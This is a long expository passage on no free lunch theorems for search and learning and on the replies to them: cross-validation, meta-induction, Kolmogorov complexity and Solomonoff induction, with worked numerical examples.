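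Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, states that search methods tie exactly when, whatever points they have already seen, the following holds for any given value: every unseen point is equally likely to have it. His example is a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidate strings from the better ones found so far. Suppose a thousand strings from one family have an average score of 0.7, and a thousand from another average 0.3. If the condition holds, this difference is a coincidence and gives no reason to draw the next string from the first family.

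The condition is weaker than the one behind the learning theorem, under which seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, so a tie between search methods does not imply a tie between learners. In the example with the unknown ordering, a 1 at the right-hand point raises the probability of a 1 at the middle point from 1/2 to 2/3. A learner can use that to predict better than chance, but it does not help a searcher choose where to look next, because the probability for the left-hand point also rises to 2/3. Similarly, in Laplace's rule of succession, past flips of a coin help to predict the next one, but if the flips were hidden under cups, no cup would be a better choice than any other.

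### Functions with short programs

Streeter's main exception concerns functions that a short program can compute. For a search over 500-byte strings with 4-byte scores, a complete list of scores would take up about 2^4005 bits, but in practice the scoring function is a program of perhaps tens of megabytes. We can therefore ask what happens if we allow only functions whose shortest program is at most *k* bits long.

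A very short program can give 1,000 points values that alternate between 0 and 1. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to arrange these five hundred 0s and five hundred 1s, but fewer than 10²⁷² programs of 900 bits or less. The set of patterns that those programs can produce therefore contains the alternating pattern but not all of its rearrangements, so the set is not closed under permutation.

Streeter calculates how high the limit can be before this argument fails. For strings of 32 bytes with one-byte scores, the tie fails for every limit from some tens of bytes up to about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits. He compares that figure with the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The tie also fails, under a similar condition, if shorter programs simply have more weight, a case related to Solomonoff induction.

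However, search methods can still tie on average when every function is simple. Schumacher and colleagues point to "needle in a haystack" functions, which are 0 everywhere except at one point. Each has a fairly short description, because a program only needs the location of the needle. But together they form a closed set, so no method finds the needle faster than another on average. Streeter also accepts that he has not shown that any method beats random search, or that anyone would use the scores on which methods differ.

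### Continuous domains

Auger and Teytaud argued that there are free lunches when the points form a continuum, such as a line. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) corrects and clarifies their result. Ties exist on continuous domains, but under a measurability condition they occur only when the problem is essentially discrete or the function is constant.

All search methods can tie on a random continuous function only if the function is constant. A tie requires the difference between the values at two points to have the same distribution for every pair of points, however far apart. Continuity makes this difference shrink to zero as the points approach each other, so it must be zero for every pair.

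Smoothness remains an advantage when a digital computer rounds numbers to 32 or 64 bits. Wolpert and Macready considered their restriction to finite sets harmless because this rounding makes every search space finite, but a smooth function that changes little between neighbouring points still does so after rounding. A limit on steepness prevents even a finite set of functions from being closed under permutation.

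### Differences that survive equal averages

Two search methods can have the same average and still be unequal in a direct comparison. Wolpert and Macready prove this with three points, with values called low, medium and high, and two methods that each evaluate two points. The first method starts at the left, then goes to the middle after low or medium and to the right after high. The second starts in the middle, then goes to the left after low and to the right after medium. If the values from left to right are low, medium, high, the first method finds low and medium while the second finds medium and high. No function produces the reverse. For learners under zero-one loss, Wolpert's pairing of tasks rules out such an imbalance.

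*Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) describes a larger exception, self-play, in which candidate strategies compete during training to produce a champion that will face opponents later. Some training methods for self-play are better than others even when we average over all possible problems.

For example, suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and two opponents. Every game ends in a win or a loss for the candidate, so there are 16 possible tables of results. We may watch two games before naming a champion, and we succeed only if the champion beats both opponents.

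- **Test one candidate fully.** Play A against both opponents. A wins both games in 4 of the 16 tables, and we name A. In the other 12 we name B, which can beat both opponents in 3. The plan succeeds in 7 tables.
- **Test both candidates once.** Play A and B against the same opponent and name one that wins. At least one of them wins in 12 tables, and the one we name also beats the second opponent in 6. In the other 4 tables neither candidate can succeed. The plan succeeds in 6 tables.

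Both plans produce each possible pair of results equally often, as the 1997 theorem requires. Their scores differ because the champion's success also depends on games that nobody has played, whereas the theorem covers only scores based on the results seen. The scores would also be equal, at 5/8, if we judged the champion by its average result rather than its worst. Wolpert and Macready note that plans also tie in the usual biological setting, where species evolve against one another but nobody picks a champion.

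### What the theorem does not count

The theorem measures effort by the number of different points evaluated, not the time spent choosing them. A method that computes for an hour before each evaluation therefore ties with one that computes for a millisecond. Wolpert and Macready state explicitly that their results do not cover running time.

The theorems also leave out repeated visits, although many practical methods revisit points. In the three-point example with a single 1, a method that never revisits a point needs two evaluations on average to find the 1. A method that picks any of the three points at random each time needs three on average, and has an 8/27 chance of missing the 1 in its first three tries. Marshall and Hinton show that, on a refined measure of performance, methods that revisit points always perform worse than methods that don't. Keeping a record of past evaluations removes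 this disadvantage but uses some memory.

The 1997 paper proves that search algorithms also perform equally well when the function changes during the search, provided that we average their performance over all the ways it could change. If we know how the function changes, we can sometimes use that knowledge to search better. For example, if all the values move one place to the right after each evaluation, a searcher who has found a high value can follow it by moving one place to the right too.

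Finally, the theorem covers only *black-box* methods, which can learn about a function only by evaluating it. This excludes branch and bound, a standard technique that also examines partial solutions. For example, when branch and bound searches for the shortest round trip, it may find that the route through the first ten stops is already longer than the best complete trip found so far. It then discards every trip that begins with that route, without evaluating those trips.

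## Do the theorems make every learning method equally good?

Researchers often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*. They hide part of the known data, let each method predict the hidden part from the rest, and adopt the method that makes the fewest mistakes. Anti-cross-validation is the same, except that they adopt the method that makes the most. Wolpert concluded from his theorems that cross-validation has no more justification than anti-cross-validation, because both have the same average error on unseen cases. His claim was about what anyone can prove without assumptions about the task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that he did not claim the two are equal in practice.

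*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) gives an example with two simple methods. Applied to the bowls of oatmeal, the "majority" method predicts that every new kind of bowl will be whatever most known kinds are, and the "anti-majority" method predicts the opposite. If all bowls are alike, cross-validation picks the majority method and is always right, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong. But anti-cross-validation has an average error of 1/2 over all labellings, so it must do better than chance on some other labellings. Cross-validation does worse than chance on those, because the two procedures always make opposite predictions.

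Such cases need not be bizarre. Suppose exactly four of the eight kinds of bowl are tasty, all such labellings are equally likely, and the eater has tried six kinds picked at random. If four of the six were tasty, the two remaining kinds must both be bad. The majority method correctly predicts four of the six known bowls from the other five, so cross-validation picks it and gets both unseen kinds wrong. If two of the six were tasty, both remaining kinds must be tasty, and cross-validation again gets both wrong. If three were tasty, one remaining kind is tasty and the other is not, so cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each get one right. The expected error is 5/7 for cross-validation and 2/7 for anti-cross-validation.

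### Is the uniform average an assumption about the world?

Wolpert's theorem gives every labelling equal weight, which makes it impossible to learn anything about unseen cases. Rao, Gordon and Spears made this objection in 1995, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree. The tie between methods under equal weights is therefore little help in choosing a method when learning is possible. Methods also tie under some unequal weights, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that these weights must keep a certain symmetry, so the tie may still only reflect weights that hinder learning.

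Equal weights also imply more confidence than they seem to. Someone who gives every sequence of 10,000 coin flips the same probability is more than 99.99 per cent sure, before the first flip, that between 48 and 52 per cent will be heads. For endless sequences, the same weighting gives probability 1 to the sequence being one that no program can generate, so it rules out in advance nearly everything a learner could find.

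Wolpert answers that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, and that he never treated it as a description of the world or of rational ignorance. He argues that pointing to the uneven distribution of real tasks is not enough, because some uneven distributions favour one method and others favour its rival. If we average over all possible distributions instead of all tasks, the methods tie again. He considers this the main message of the theorems.

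Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that this average brings back the uniform weighting at a higher level. With three bowls of oatmeal, a distribution gives each of the eight possible histories a probability, and these add up to 1. If we average evenly over all such distributions, each history gets a probability of 1/8, because nothing distinguishes one history from another. A method's expected error under a mixture of distributions is the average of its expected errors under each of them, so averaging over distributions gives the same result as weighting the histories equally from the start.

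Wolpert argued in 1996 that anyone who uses a learning method must show that it does better than chance on the true distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has the burden of proof, because he has not explained why there should be a probability distribution over learning situations. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, equal weights need a justification, since philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that they are the objective way to express indifference. If the probabilities are physical chances, someone has to explain what process draws tasks at random and why it gives each the same chance.

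This refutes the claim that all methods are equally good, but part of Wolpert's answer still holds. The world with four tasty kinds is far from uniform, yet anti-cross-validation does better there than cross-validation. So to defend cross-validation, we need to say something about what kind of structure the task has, not just that it has structure.

### Comparing failures and successes without weights

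The theorems' other lesson, that no learner is best, does not depend on a weighting. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, studies learners that see an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict each digit before it appears. In the simplest case, a learner succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. Each finite beginning has only one continuation that the learner predicts without error. We can number the finite beginnings 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we can also number the sequences on which the learner succeeds. But the set of all endless sequences is uncountable, meaning that no such numbering can include them all. Every learner therefore fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it succeeds on.

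Under a more lenient standard, a learner can succeed on uncountably many sequences, so counting no longer separates success from failure. Suppose a learner may make infinitely many mistakes, as long as the fraction of its predictions that are wrong shrinks to zero. A learner that always predicts 0 then succeeds on any sequence whose 1s occur only at square-numbered positions (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). There are uncountably many such sequences because each of those positions can hold either digit.

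Belot therefore turns to topology, and explains the idea with a game. Two players take turns adding blocks of digits to an endless sequence. The builder, who goes first, wants the sequence to belong to a certain set, and the spoiler wants it to fall outside. If the spoiler has a strategy that always wins, the set is *meagre*, a precise mathematical sense of "very rare". The sequences on which a learner succeeds form a meagre set, because at each turn the spoiler can run the learner and keep adding digits it does not predict, until more than half of its predictions so far have been wrong. The share of mistakes then keeps rising above a half, so it cannot shrink to zero.

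Belot also considers the case in which both the learner and the sequence must be computable. Successes are still rare under a version of the topological test that adds a computability requirement. This result is more telling because we cannot blame the failures on the sequences, since for each one, some program predicts it perfectly.

A meagre set can still have probability 1, though. In endless flips of a fair coin, the share of heads converges to a half with probability 1. Yet the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set, because any finite series of flips can be followed by a run of heads long enough to move the share well away from a half. Using topology avoids the uniform average, but whether a set is meagre does not tell us how likely a learner is to meet the sequences in it.

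Belot's proof that some learners are strictly better than others, though none is best, counts against Wolpert's claim that all are equal. For example, suppose one learner always predicts 0. A second predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on until the data break that pattern, and then always predicts 0. The second learner succeeds wherever the first does, and also on the alternating sequence. Adding another pattern in the same way would improve it again.

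### Methods that take a model as an input

The theorems treat a learning method as a procedure that receives only data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that many standard methods also need a *model*, such as a list of candidate rules, which the user supplies. For example, a method can't pick the rule with the fewest mistakes until someone specifies which rules to consider. We can therefore ask whether a method makes good use of whatever model it receives, instead of whether it succeeds in every possible world.

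Cross-validation has a performance guarantee when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. A simplified version trains *m* candidate methods on half of *n* examples and uses the other half to choose between them. The expected error of the chosen method then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *m* / *n*). With 10,000 examples, this bound is about 0.021 for 100 candidates and 0.037 for a million. Anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that does worst on the second half, has an expected error within the same bound of the worst candidate's.

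With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, cross-validation can do worse than anti-cross-validation by at most 0.043 on any task, but it can do better by almost 1. Their averages can still be equal if nearly every fresh case is new, because large advantages on a few tasks can balance tiny disadvantages on a vast number of others. Wolpert mentions this possibility.

The example with four tasty kinds does not break the limit, because we counted errors there only on the two unseen kinds. Suppose instead that all eight kinds are equally common, and we count errors on fresh bowls of any kind. Each procedure gives every bowl the same label, so both are wrong exactly half the time.

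Bayesian learning has a similar defence. The user supplies prior probabilities, and the method updates them as data come in. People who really hold those prior beliefs must expect the resulting predictions to have the lowest error available, so for them the predictions with the highest expected error cannot be equally justified.

None of this justifies the model itself. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a shopper who predicts whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Suppose the shopper plots past mangoes on a chart and considers only rules that separate good from bad with a straight line. Learning theory limits how far the chosen line is likely to fall short of the best line, but even the best line may predict badly. If only mangoes of medium softness are good, no straight line will separate them from the others. Allowing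 curves might provide a better rule, but the shopper would need more mangoes to find it.

The theory measures how rich a class of rules is by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a chart it is 3, because lines can separate three well-placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, treats the argument for simple classes as advice on how to reach a goal. Anyone who wants strong guarantees should choose a class with a low VC dimension, but they need prior knowledge to judge when the class is too simple for the task.

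That prior knowledge comes from earlier inductions, which had assumptions of their own. Any reason to think that the examples are independent draws from an unchanging distribution also comes from earlier inductions. Some philosophers find this regress less troubling than the circle Hume described. Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption every induction needs. If each induction relies on its own local assumption, we can examine these assumptions one at a time. Sober did not think this answered the sceptic. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and they conclude that fully justifying a machine learning result leads back to the original problem of induction.

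The defence also works poorly for deep neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a large network can represent so many functions that guarantees based on the richness of the class no longer place a useful limit on error. Yet these networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. A common explanation is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit. But this simplicity is a property of a single function, not of the class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links it to low error on new cases.

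### Can experience or evolution supply the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that inductive bias cannot ultimately come from choosing models that have worked before. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, the observations *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11 are consistent with 19¹⁶ functions, split evenly among the 19 possible values of *f*(0).

Choosing a small class does not settle the matter. Suppose we do arithmetic modulo 19, so that 19 counts as 0, 20 as 1 and so on. There are 361 functions of the form *ax* + *b*, and only *f*(*x*) = *x* fits the three observations, so this class predicts that *f*(0) = 0. But there are also 361 functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, and again only one fits:

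*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11).

This one predicts that *f*(0) = 9. The cubic class is no larger than the linear one, though it looks more contrived. A learner limited to linear functions will do badly if the cubic function is the true one, and a learner limited to the cubic class will do badly if the true function is *f*(*x*) = *x*.

Testing hypotheses on new data does not solve the problem unless something guides the choice of hypotheses. Suppose a scientist picks one of the 19¹⁶ functions at random, tests it on two more inputs, and starts again if it fails. On average, one pick in 361 passes, and its prediction for the next untested input still has only a 1/19 chance of being right.

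The same counting argument applies to past success on whole tasks. There are 19¹⁹ (about 2 × 10²⁴) functions on these 19 points. Suppose *f*(*x*) = *x* was the right answer to each of the last thousand tasks. If all sequences of tasks have equal weight, the chance that it is also right for the next task is still 1 in 19¹⁹.

Evolution can strengthen a bias but cannot create one from nothing. In the toy model of natural selection by Ebtekar and colleagues, creatures that have survived three days do no better than chance on the fourth if the first population contained every function in equal proportions. But suppose one creature in a hundred starts with *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the rest are spread evenly over all the functions. All of the one per cent survive the inputs 4, 8 and 11, but only one in 6,859 of the rest do. About 98.6 per cent of the survivors then have *f*(*x*) = *x*, and nearly 99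 per cent of all survivors live through the fourth day.

Ebtekar and colleagues expect real populations to start out uneven, because molecules that rearrange at random form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones. This might explain how living things came to learn well, but it gives a sceptic no reason to trust what they have learned, since our knowledge of molecules also comes from induction.

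*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorems make general intelligence "essentially futile", which contradicts our experience. This is a strong argument about what the world is like. Selection in the toy model follows the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, so a person who began with even one per cent confidence in an orderly world would by now be almost certain of it, although that initial confidence could not have come from experience.

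### Following whatever has worked

Schurz accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, but he argues that one strategy, *meta-induction*, is the best available whatever happens. It applies induction to methods rather than directly to events. A meta-inductivist compares the past records of all accessible methods and relies on the predictions of those that have done best. If a fortune-teller had a better record than science, the meta-inductivist would follow the fortune-teller.

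Copying the forecaster with the best record so far can give a wrong prediction every time, even when each forecaster is right half the time. Suppose an optimist always predicts a tasty bowl, a pessimist always predicts a bad one, and the copier follows the optimist when their records are level. The bowls alternate, starting with a bad one. On the first morning the copier follows the optimist and is wrong. The pessimist now leads, so on the second morning the copier predicts a bad bowl and is wrong again. The forecasters are then level, and the cycle repeats.

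Schurz's preferred version avoids this problem by averaging the forecasters' predictions, giving more weight to those with better records. Suppose the loss for each prediction is its distance from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *m* forecasters and *n* rounds, its average loss exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*), whatever the sequence of events. For ten forecasters, this limit is 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000.

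Wolpert accepts such guarantees and agrees that they need no probabilities. They compare methods on the same sequence, and the theorems allow these comparisons to be lopsided. But averaged over all sequences, meta-induction has the same loss as every other method. Standard Bayesian decision theory ranks methods by expected loss, so Wolpert denies that the guarantee is a reason to prefer meta-induction or that it solves Hume's problem. He adds that the guarantee means little for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and do not switch after every result. A small pool of theories makes the guarantee tighter, but the best theory in it may be poor.

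Part of the exchange between Wolpert and Schurz rests on a misunderstanding. Wolpert criticises Schurz for favouring equal weights on frequencies, as in Laplace's rule of succession. He points out that statistical physics instead gives equal weight to patterns, such as the arrangements of magnetic spins in a material, and that thousands of experiments support this approach. Schurz replies that he never endorsed equal weights on frequencies, and that people who do are describing rational belief, not physical chance.

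Schurz also concedes that meta-induction does slightly worse than the best method in the short run, and that when loss is measured by distance, its uniform average is no better than any other method's. He grants that for every distribution on which meta-induction based on cross-validation does well, there is another on which its "anti" version does equally well. But he answers that his guarantee covers every method the forecaster can access. If the forecaster can see the anti version's predictions, meta-induction will come to rely on them wherever they are the most successful.

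He argues that meta-induction does well where there are regularities to find and avoids heavy losses where there are none. Equal weights give probability zero to all the infinite sequences on which meta-induction permanently beats inferior methods, even though there are uncountably many. He sees no reason to rule these sequences out from the start.

They disagree about how to choose between methods that have the same average. Meta-induction has no advantage in expected loss under equal weights, but a person who wants never to fall far behind an available rival still has a reason to prefer it.

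Someone still has to choose the methods in meta-induction's pool. If the pool contains only *f*(*x*) = *x* and the cubic function, both have perfect records after three observations, so meta-induction gives equal weight to 0 and 9 as the value of *f*(0). If it contains all 19¹⁹ functions, all 19 values get equal weight. The upper bound on the extra loss is then about 3 even after all 19 inputs, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

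Schurz considers only accessible methods, which leaves fewer to compare, and Ebtekar and colleagues use the same idea to distinguish the two functions. It is easy to write a program that settles on *f*(*x*) = *x* after seeing only that *f*(4) = 4. A program that picked out the cubic function before seeing all three values would need equivalent information built in.

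## Can a preference for simple explanations make one learner good at everything computable?

Building extra information into a program makes it longer. A learner that favoured short programs would therefore have a bias without anyone having to name the kinds of task it should be good at. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes this idea to its limit by considering every possible program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents the method as proof that general learning is possible, because it assumes only that the environment has some structure, without specifying what kind.

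### Why most tasks are nearly random

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* in some fixed programming language. A very short program can output a million 1s in a row, but the shortest program that outputs a record of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the record, because it can do little better than contain the whole record.

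We can show this by counting. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*+1) programs of *n* − *k* bits or fewer, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^(*k*−1) has a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string. Fewer than one in 512 can be shortened by at least ten bits, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ by at least a hundred. This holds for every programming language, because the argument uses only the number of short programs.

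Labelling each of a thousand kinds of oatmeal as tasty or not gives a string of 1,000 bits. Nearly all such strings look like the results of coin flips, so a uniform average over labellings gives nearly all its weight to these random-looking ones.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use this count to prove a no free lunch theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Their proof treats a classifier as a way to compress labels. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability *p*, a standard coding method can store that label in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. The classifier's program and the coded labels together describe all the labels, and this description is short if the classifier is small and gives the correct labels high probabilities. But random labels almost never have a short description, so for almost every set of random labels, no small classifier does well.

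For a million random labels of two kinds, the theorem gives a probability of at least 999,999 in a million that no classifier with a program of at most 10,000 bits saves more than about 10,050 bits, ignoring a small constant. Saving that much corresponds to being right about 56 per cent of the time. The limit applies even to classifiers chosen after seeing all the labels, which Wolpert's theorem does not cover. A classifier with a million-bit program can still memorise the labels, but then the description is no shorter than the labels were.

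### A mixture of all programs

The number of bits needed to store an outcome is also a measure of error, called *log loss*. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, one who gave it 1/4 loses two, and one who gave it 1 loses none. The losses over a sequence add up to log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability the forecaster gave the whole sequence.

Suppose a forecaster called Coin always gives a tasty bowl a probability of 1/2, and another called Always T gives it a probability of 1. A mixture starts with a weight of 1/2 on each. After ten tasty bowls, Coin has lost ten bits. The mixture gave this history a probability of 1/2 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 1/2, for a loss of just under one bit, and it gives another tasty bowl a probability of 99.95 per cent. If the eleventh bowl is bad, Always T's weight falls to zero and the mixture makes the same predictions as Coin from then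 on. The mixture's total loss is then 12 bits, one more than Coin's.

The same reasoning works for any list of forecasters. If forecaster *i* gives the data *x* a probability νᵢ(*x*) and has weight *w*ᵢ, the mixture gives the data the probability

ξ(*x*) = *w*₁ν₁(*x*) + *w*₂ν₂(*x*) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(*x*) is at least *w*ᵢνᵢ(*x*) for each *i*. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of forecaster *i* + log₂(1/*w*ᵢ).

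Solomonoff induction is this mixture with all programs as its forecasters. It uses programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another, and gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2^−*l*. The weights then add up to at most 1. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide from 2007, describes the same mixture as a computer fed with coin flips, where *M*(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with *x*. A given 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, because 20 flips have to match its bits. The program can use later flips as random numbers, so the mixture also includes forecasters that give probabilities, such as one that gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next digit being 0 or 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. Solomonoff also described a version that rescales them.

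If a rival has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than the rival in total, however many digits there are. Over a million digits, that is an average of at most 0.00002 bits per digit. If the rival predicts every digit correctly and with certainty, the mixture can give the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, because it loses at least one bit each time.

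Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also shows that if the data come from any computable process, even one that involves chance, the predictions of a mixture of this kind that includes the process approach the true probabilities with probability 1. This is close to generality in sense 2, low regret against every program. But the guarantee is weak against a long program. If the program has a weight of 2^−1,000,000, the permitted difference is a million bits, so nothing is guaranteed until there are more than a million digits of data.

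This is consistent with the no free lunch theorems. When all sequences have equal weight, always giving both digits a probability of 1/2 achieves the lowest average log loss. If Coin has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ in the mixture, the mixture loses at most ten bits more than Coin on any sequence of 1,000 digits. On a sequence that a 50-bit program prints, the mixture loses at most 50 bits, while Coin loses 1,000. But the mixture can beat Coin by 50 bits or more on at most one sequence in 2⁵⁰. These gains barely affect a uniform average because they occur on so few sequences.

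### Labelling cases without feedback

A sequence predictor finds out after each guess whether it was right, but a classifier usually gets its labelled examples first and no feedback after that. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask whether a preference for short programs helps with classification too.

Suppose a learner knows the labels of all but three of a very large number of cases, and all the known labels are "tasty". The labelling that calls every case tasty has a short program, so its weight stays above some fixed value however many cases there are. A program for a labelling with exceptions among the three unseen cases has to specify where they are, so the weight of each such labelling shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. The best guess is therefore "tasty". When the known labels are mixed, the learner can choose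 whichever constant answer has the lower expected error, which is at most 1/2. Its overall expected error is therefore below 1/2, which is a free lunch. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that some advantage exists.

They prove a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. When the examples are a small random share of a large and easily described set of cases, the learner's error on the rest is at most roughly 2*C*/*m*, where *C* is the complexity of the true labelling in bits and *m* is the number of examples. With a complexity of 500 bits and 100,000 examples, the limit is about 1 per cent. This rough formula leaves out constants, which could double the limit if each is a few hundred bits.

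A learner that prefers simple rules can get every unseen case wrong, even when the true rule is simple, if its examples are not well spread. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and label each with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule consistent with those examples is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. Examples chosen by coin flips would probably have revealed the true rule.

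### Why simple functions can be hard to search

A preference for simplicity helps search much less than it helps prediction. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) give each function a probability roughly proportional to 2^−*K*, where *K* is the function's complexity given the points and possible values. They prove that, if there are enough points, search methods do not all perform equally well on average under this distribution. Streeter had already shown this under more technical conditions.

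Their proof compares needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 0 except for a single 1. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function however many points there are. If the 1 is at a typical point among a million, the program needs about 20 bits to specify which one. The two functions have the same values in a different order but different probabilities, so Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie fails. A search does better if it starts with points that are easy to describe.

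But the gain is limited. There are *N* of these functions, one for each point, and each has a probability of at least *c*/*N* for some constant *c*. Together they have at least *c* of the total probability, however large *N* becomes. When every location is equally likely, finding the needle takes (*N* + 1)/2 evaluations on average, so the overall average is at least *c*(*N* + 1)/2, even for methods that no computer could carry out. If *c* were a thousandth, this minimum would be about 500 evaluations for a million points and 500,000 for a billion.

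Everitt and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this result, because *c* may be tiny. Their second proof, for computable methods, uses a program that simulates the method and constructs its worst function. For a method with a 100-bit description, that proof gives a constant of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Some methods could still be much faster than others in practice, but the result shows that a bias towards simplicity does not make search efficient in general. Agents face a similar choice between exploring and exploiting, and Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence extends the same weighting to them.

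### No computer can run it

For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the predictor's log loss is at least one bit per digit. A short program that runs the predictor and reverses its answers has no loss on that sequence, so the predictor's regret against the program grows without limit. Solomonoff's mixture has a fixed limit on its regret against every such program, so it cannot be computable.

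The trouble comes from programs that run for a long time without printing anything. We could run all programs side by side and add a program's weight to our estimate of *M*(*x*) once it has printed *x*. The estimate rises towards the true value, but we never know how much weight the silent programs will still add, because there is no general method for telling which of them will eventually print something.

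Predictions are even harder to approximate. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), and our estimates of both numbers keep rising, so the ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can produce estimates of these predictions that only rise toward the true values. If one could, we could print 1s until its estimate for another 1 passed 1/2, then print a 0, and repeat. The estimate would always pass 1/2 eventually, because a predictor that learns every computable pattern must give another 1 a high probability after a long enough run of 1s. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, so it would never learn the sequence.

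Adding Putnam's rival to a computable mixture doesn't solve the problem, because the new mixture would have a rival of its own. Approximating Solomonoff's predictions and stopping by a computable rule doesn't help either, because the whole procedure is then a computable predictor and Putnam's construction defeats it.

Sterkenburg thinks this undermines the case for calling the mixture universal. A natural reason for comparing it only with computable methods is that people can't use any others. But the mixture isn't computable, so people can't use it either. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

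### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language, or reference machine. A program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. This is the *invariance theorem*, and it doesn't limit how long the translator can be.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In a language like Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then only ones. But there are also "gruesome" languages in which the second program is shorter, and Solomonoff induction using one of them can predict that the eleventh digit will be a 1.

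Such a language is easy to build. In one example, programs that begin with 0 print ten zeros followed by endless ones, and programs that begin with 1 run the rest of their code in the ordinary language. The new mixture gives a weight of 1/2 to that first sequence and 1/2 to the old mixture. If the old mixture gave ten zeros a probability of 1/100, then after ten zeros the new one will give a probability of about 99 per cent to the next digit being a 1. If that digit is a 0, the first sequence is ruled out and the two mixtures make the same predictions from then on.

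By that point, the new mixture has lost exactly one bit more than the old one. It gave the actual eleventh digit a low probability, but it had given the first ten zeros a higher probability than the old mixture did. The regret bound limits the total loss but allows a large loss on a single digit. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a stronger result by Leike and Hutter, that a universal predictor can have any probability distribution over the sequences of any one finite length. Therefore, for any finite amount of data, a reference machine can be chosen to support any desired predictions.

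Lattimore and Hutter say that their bias favours no kind of structured problem over another, but this is hard to maintain when a change of language can make any particular structure the simplest. The VC dimension of a class of rules doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on how the rules label cases, and Sterkenburg defends it as a robust measure of simplicity. But it gives no reason to choose one of two equally rich classes over the other.

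Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because different versions almost surely converge. Neth accepts this result but points out that it gives no reason, after any finite number of green emeralds, to expect the next one to be green rather than grue. The result also doesn't extend to the approximations that people could actually use. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation that assigns proper probabilities gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. In that case the two may never agree, and more data may even drive them towards complete disagreement.

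Two simple predictors show how this can happen. Coin gives every infinite sequence probability zero, including the sequence of all zeros, while another predictor gives that sequence probability one. If the data are all zeros, Coin will still give the next zero a probability of 50 per cent after a million digits. Neth notes that we could accept only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid.

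### What simplicity adds

The proof of the regret bound requires only that each forecaster have a positive weight, and it doesn't use program length. If we listed the forecasters in any order and gave them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the same proof would work, with a smaller bound on regret relative to the forecasters near the top of the list.

Sterkenburg makes this objection precise with a representation theorem. Feeding coin flips to universal machines yields a class of predictors. Mixing all the permitted forecasters with computable weights yields exactly the same class, even if the weights were chosen without considering program length. He therefore doubts that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, explains why these predictors succeed. Their proven reliability comes from giving every permitted forecaster some weight.

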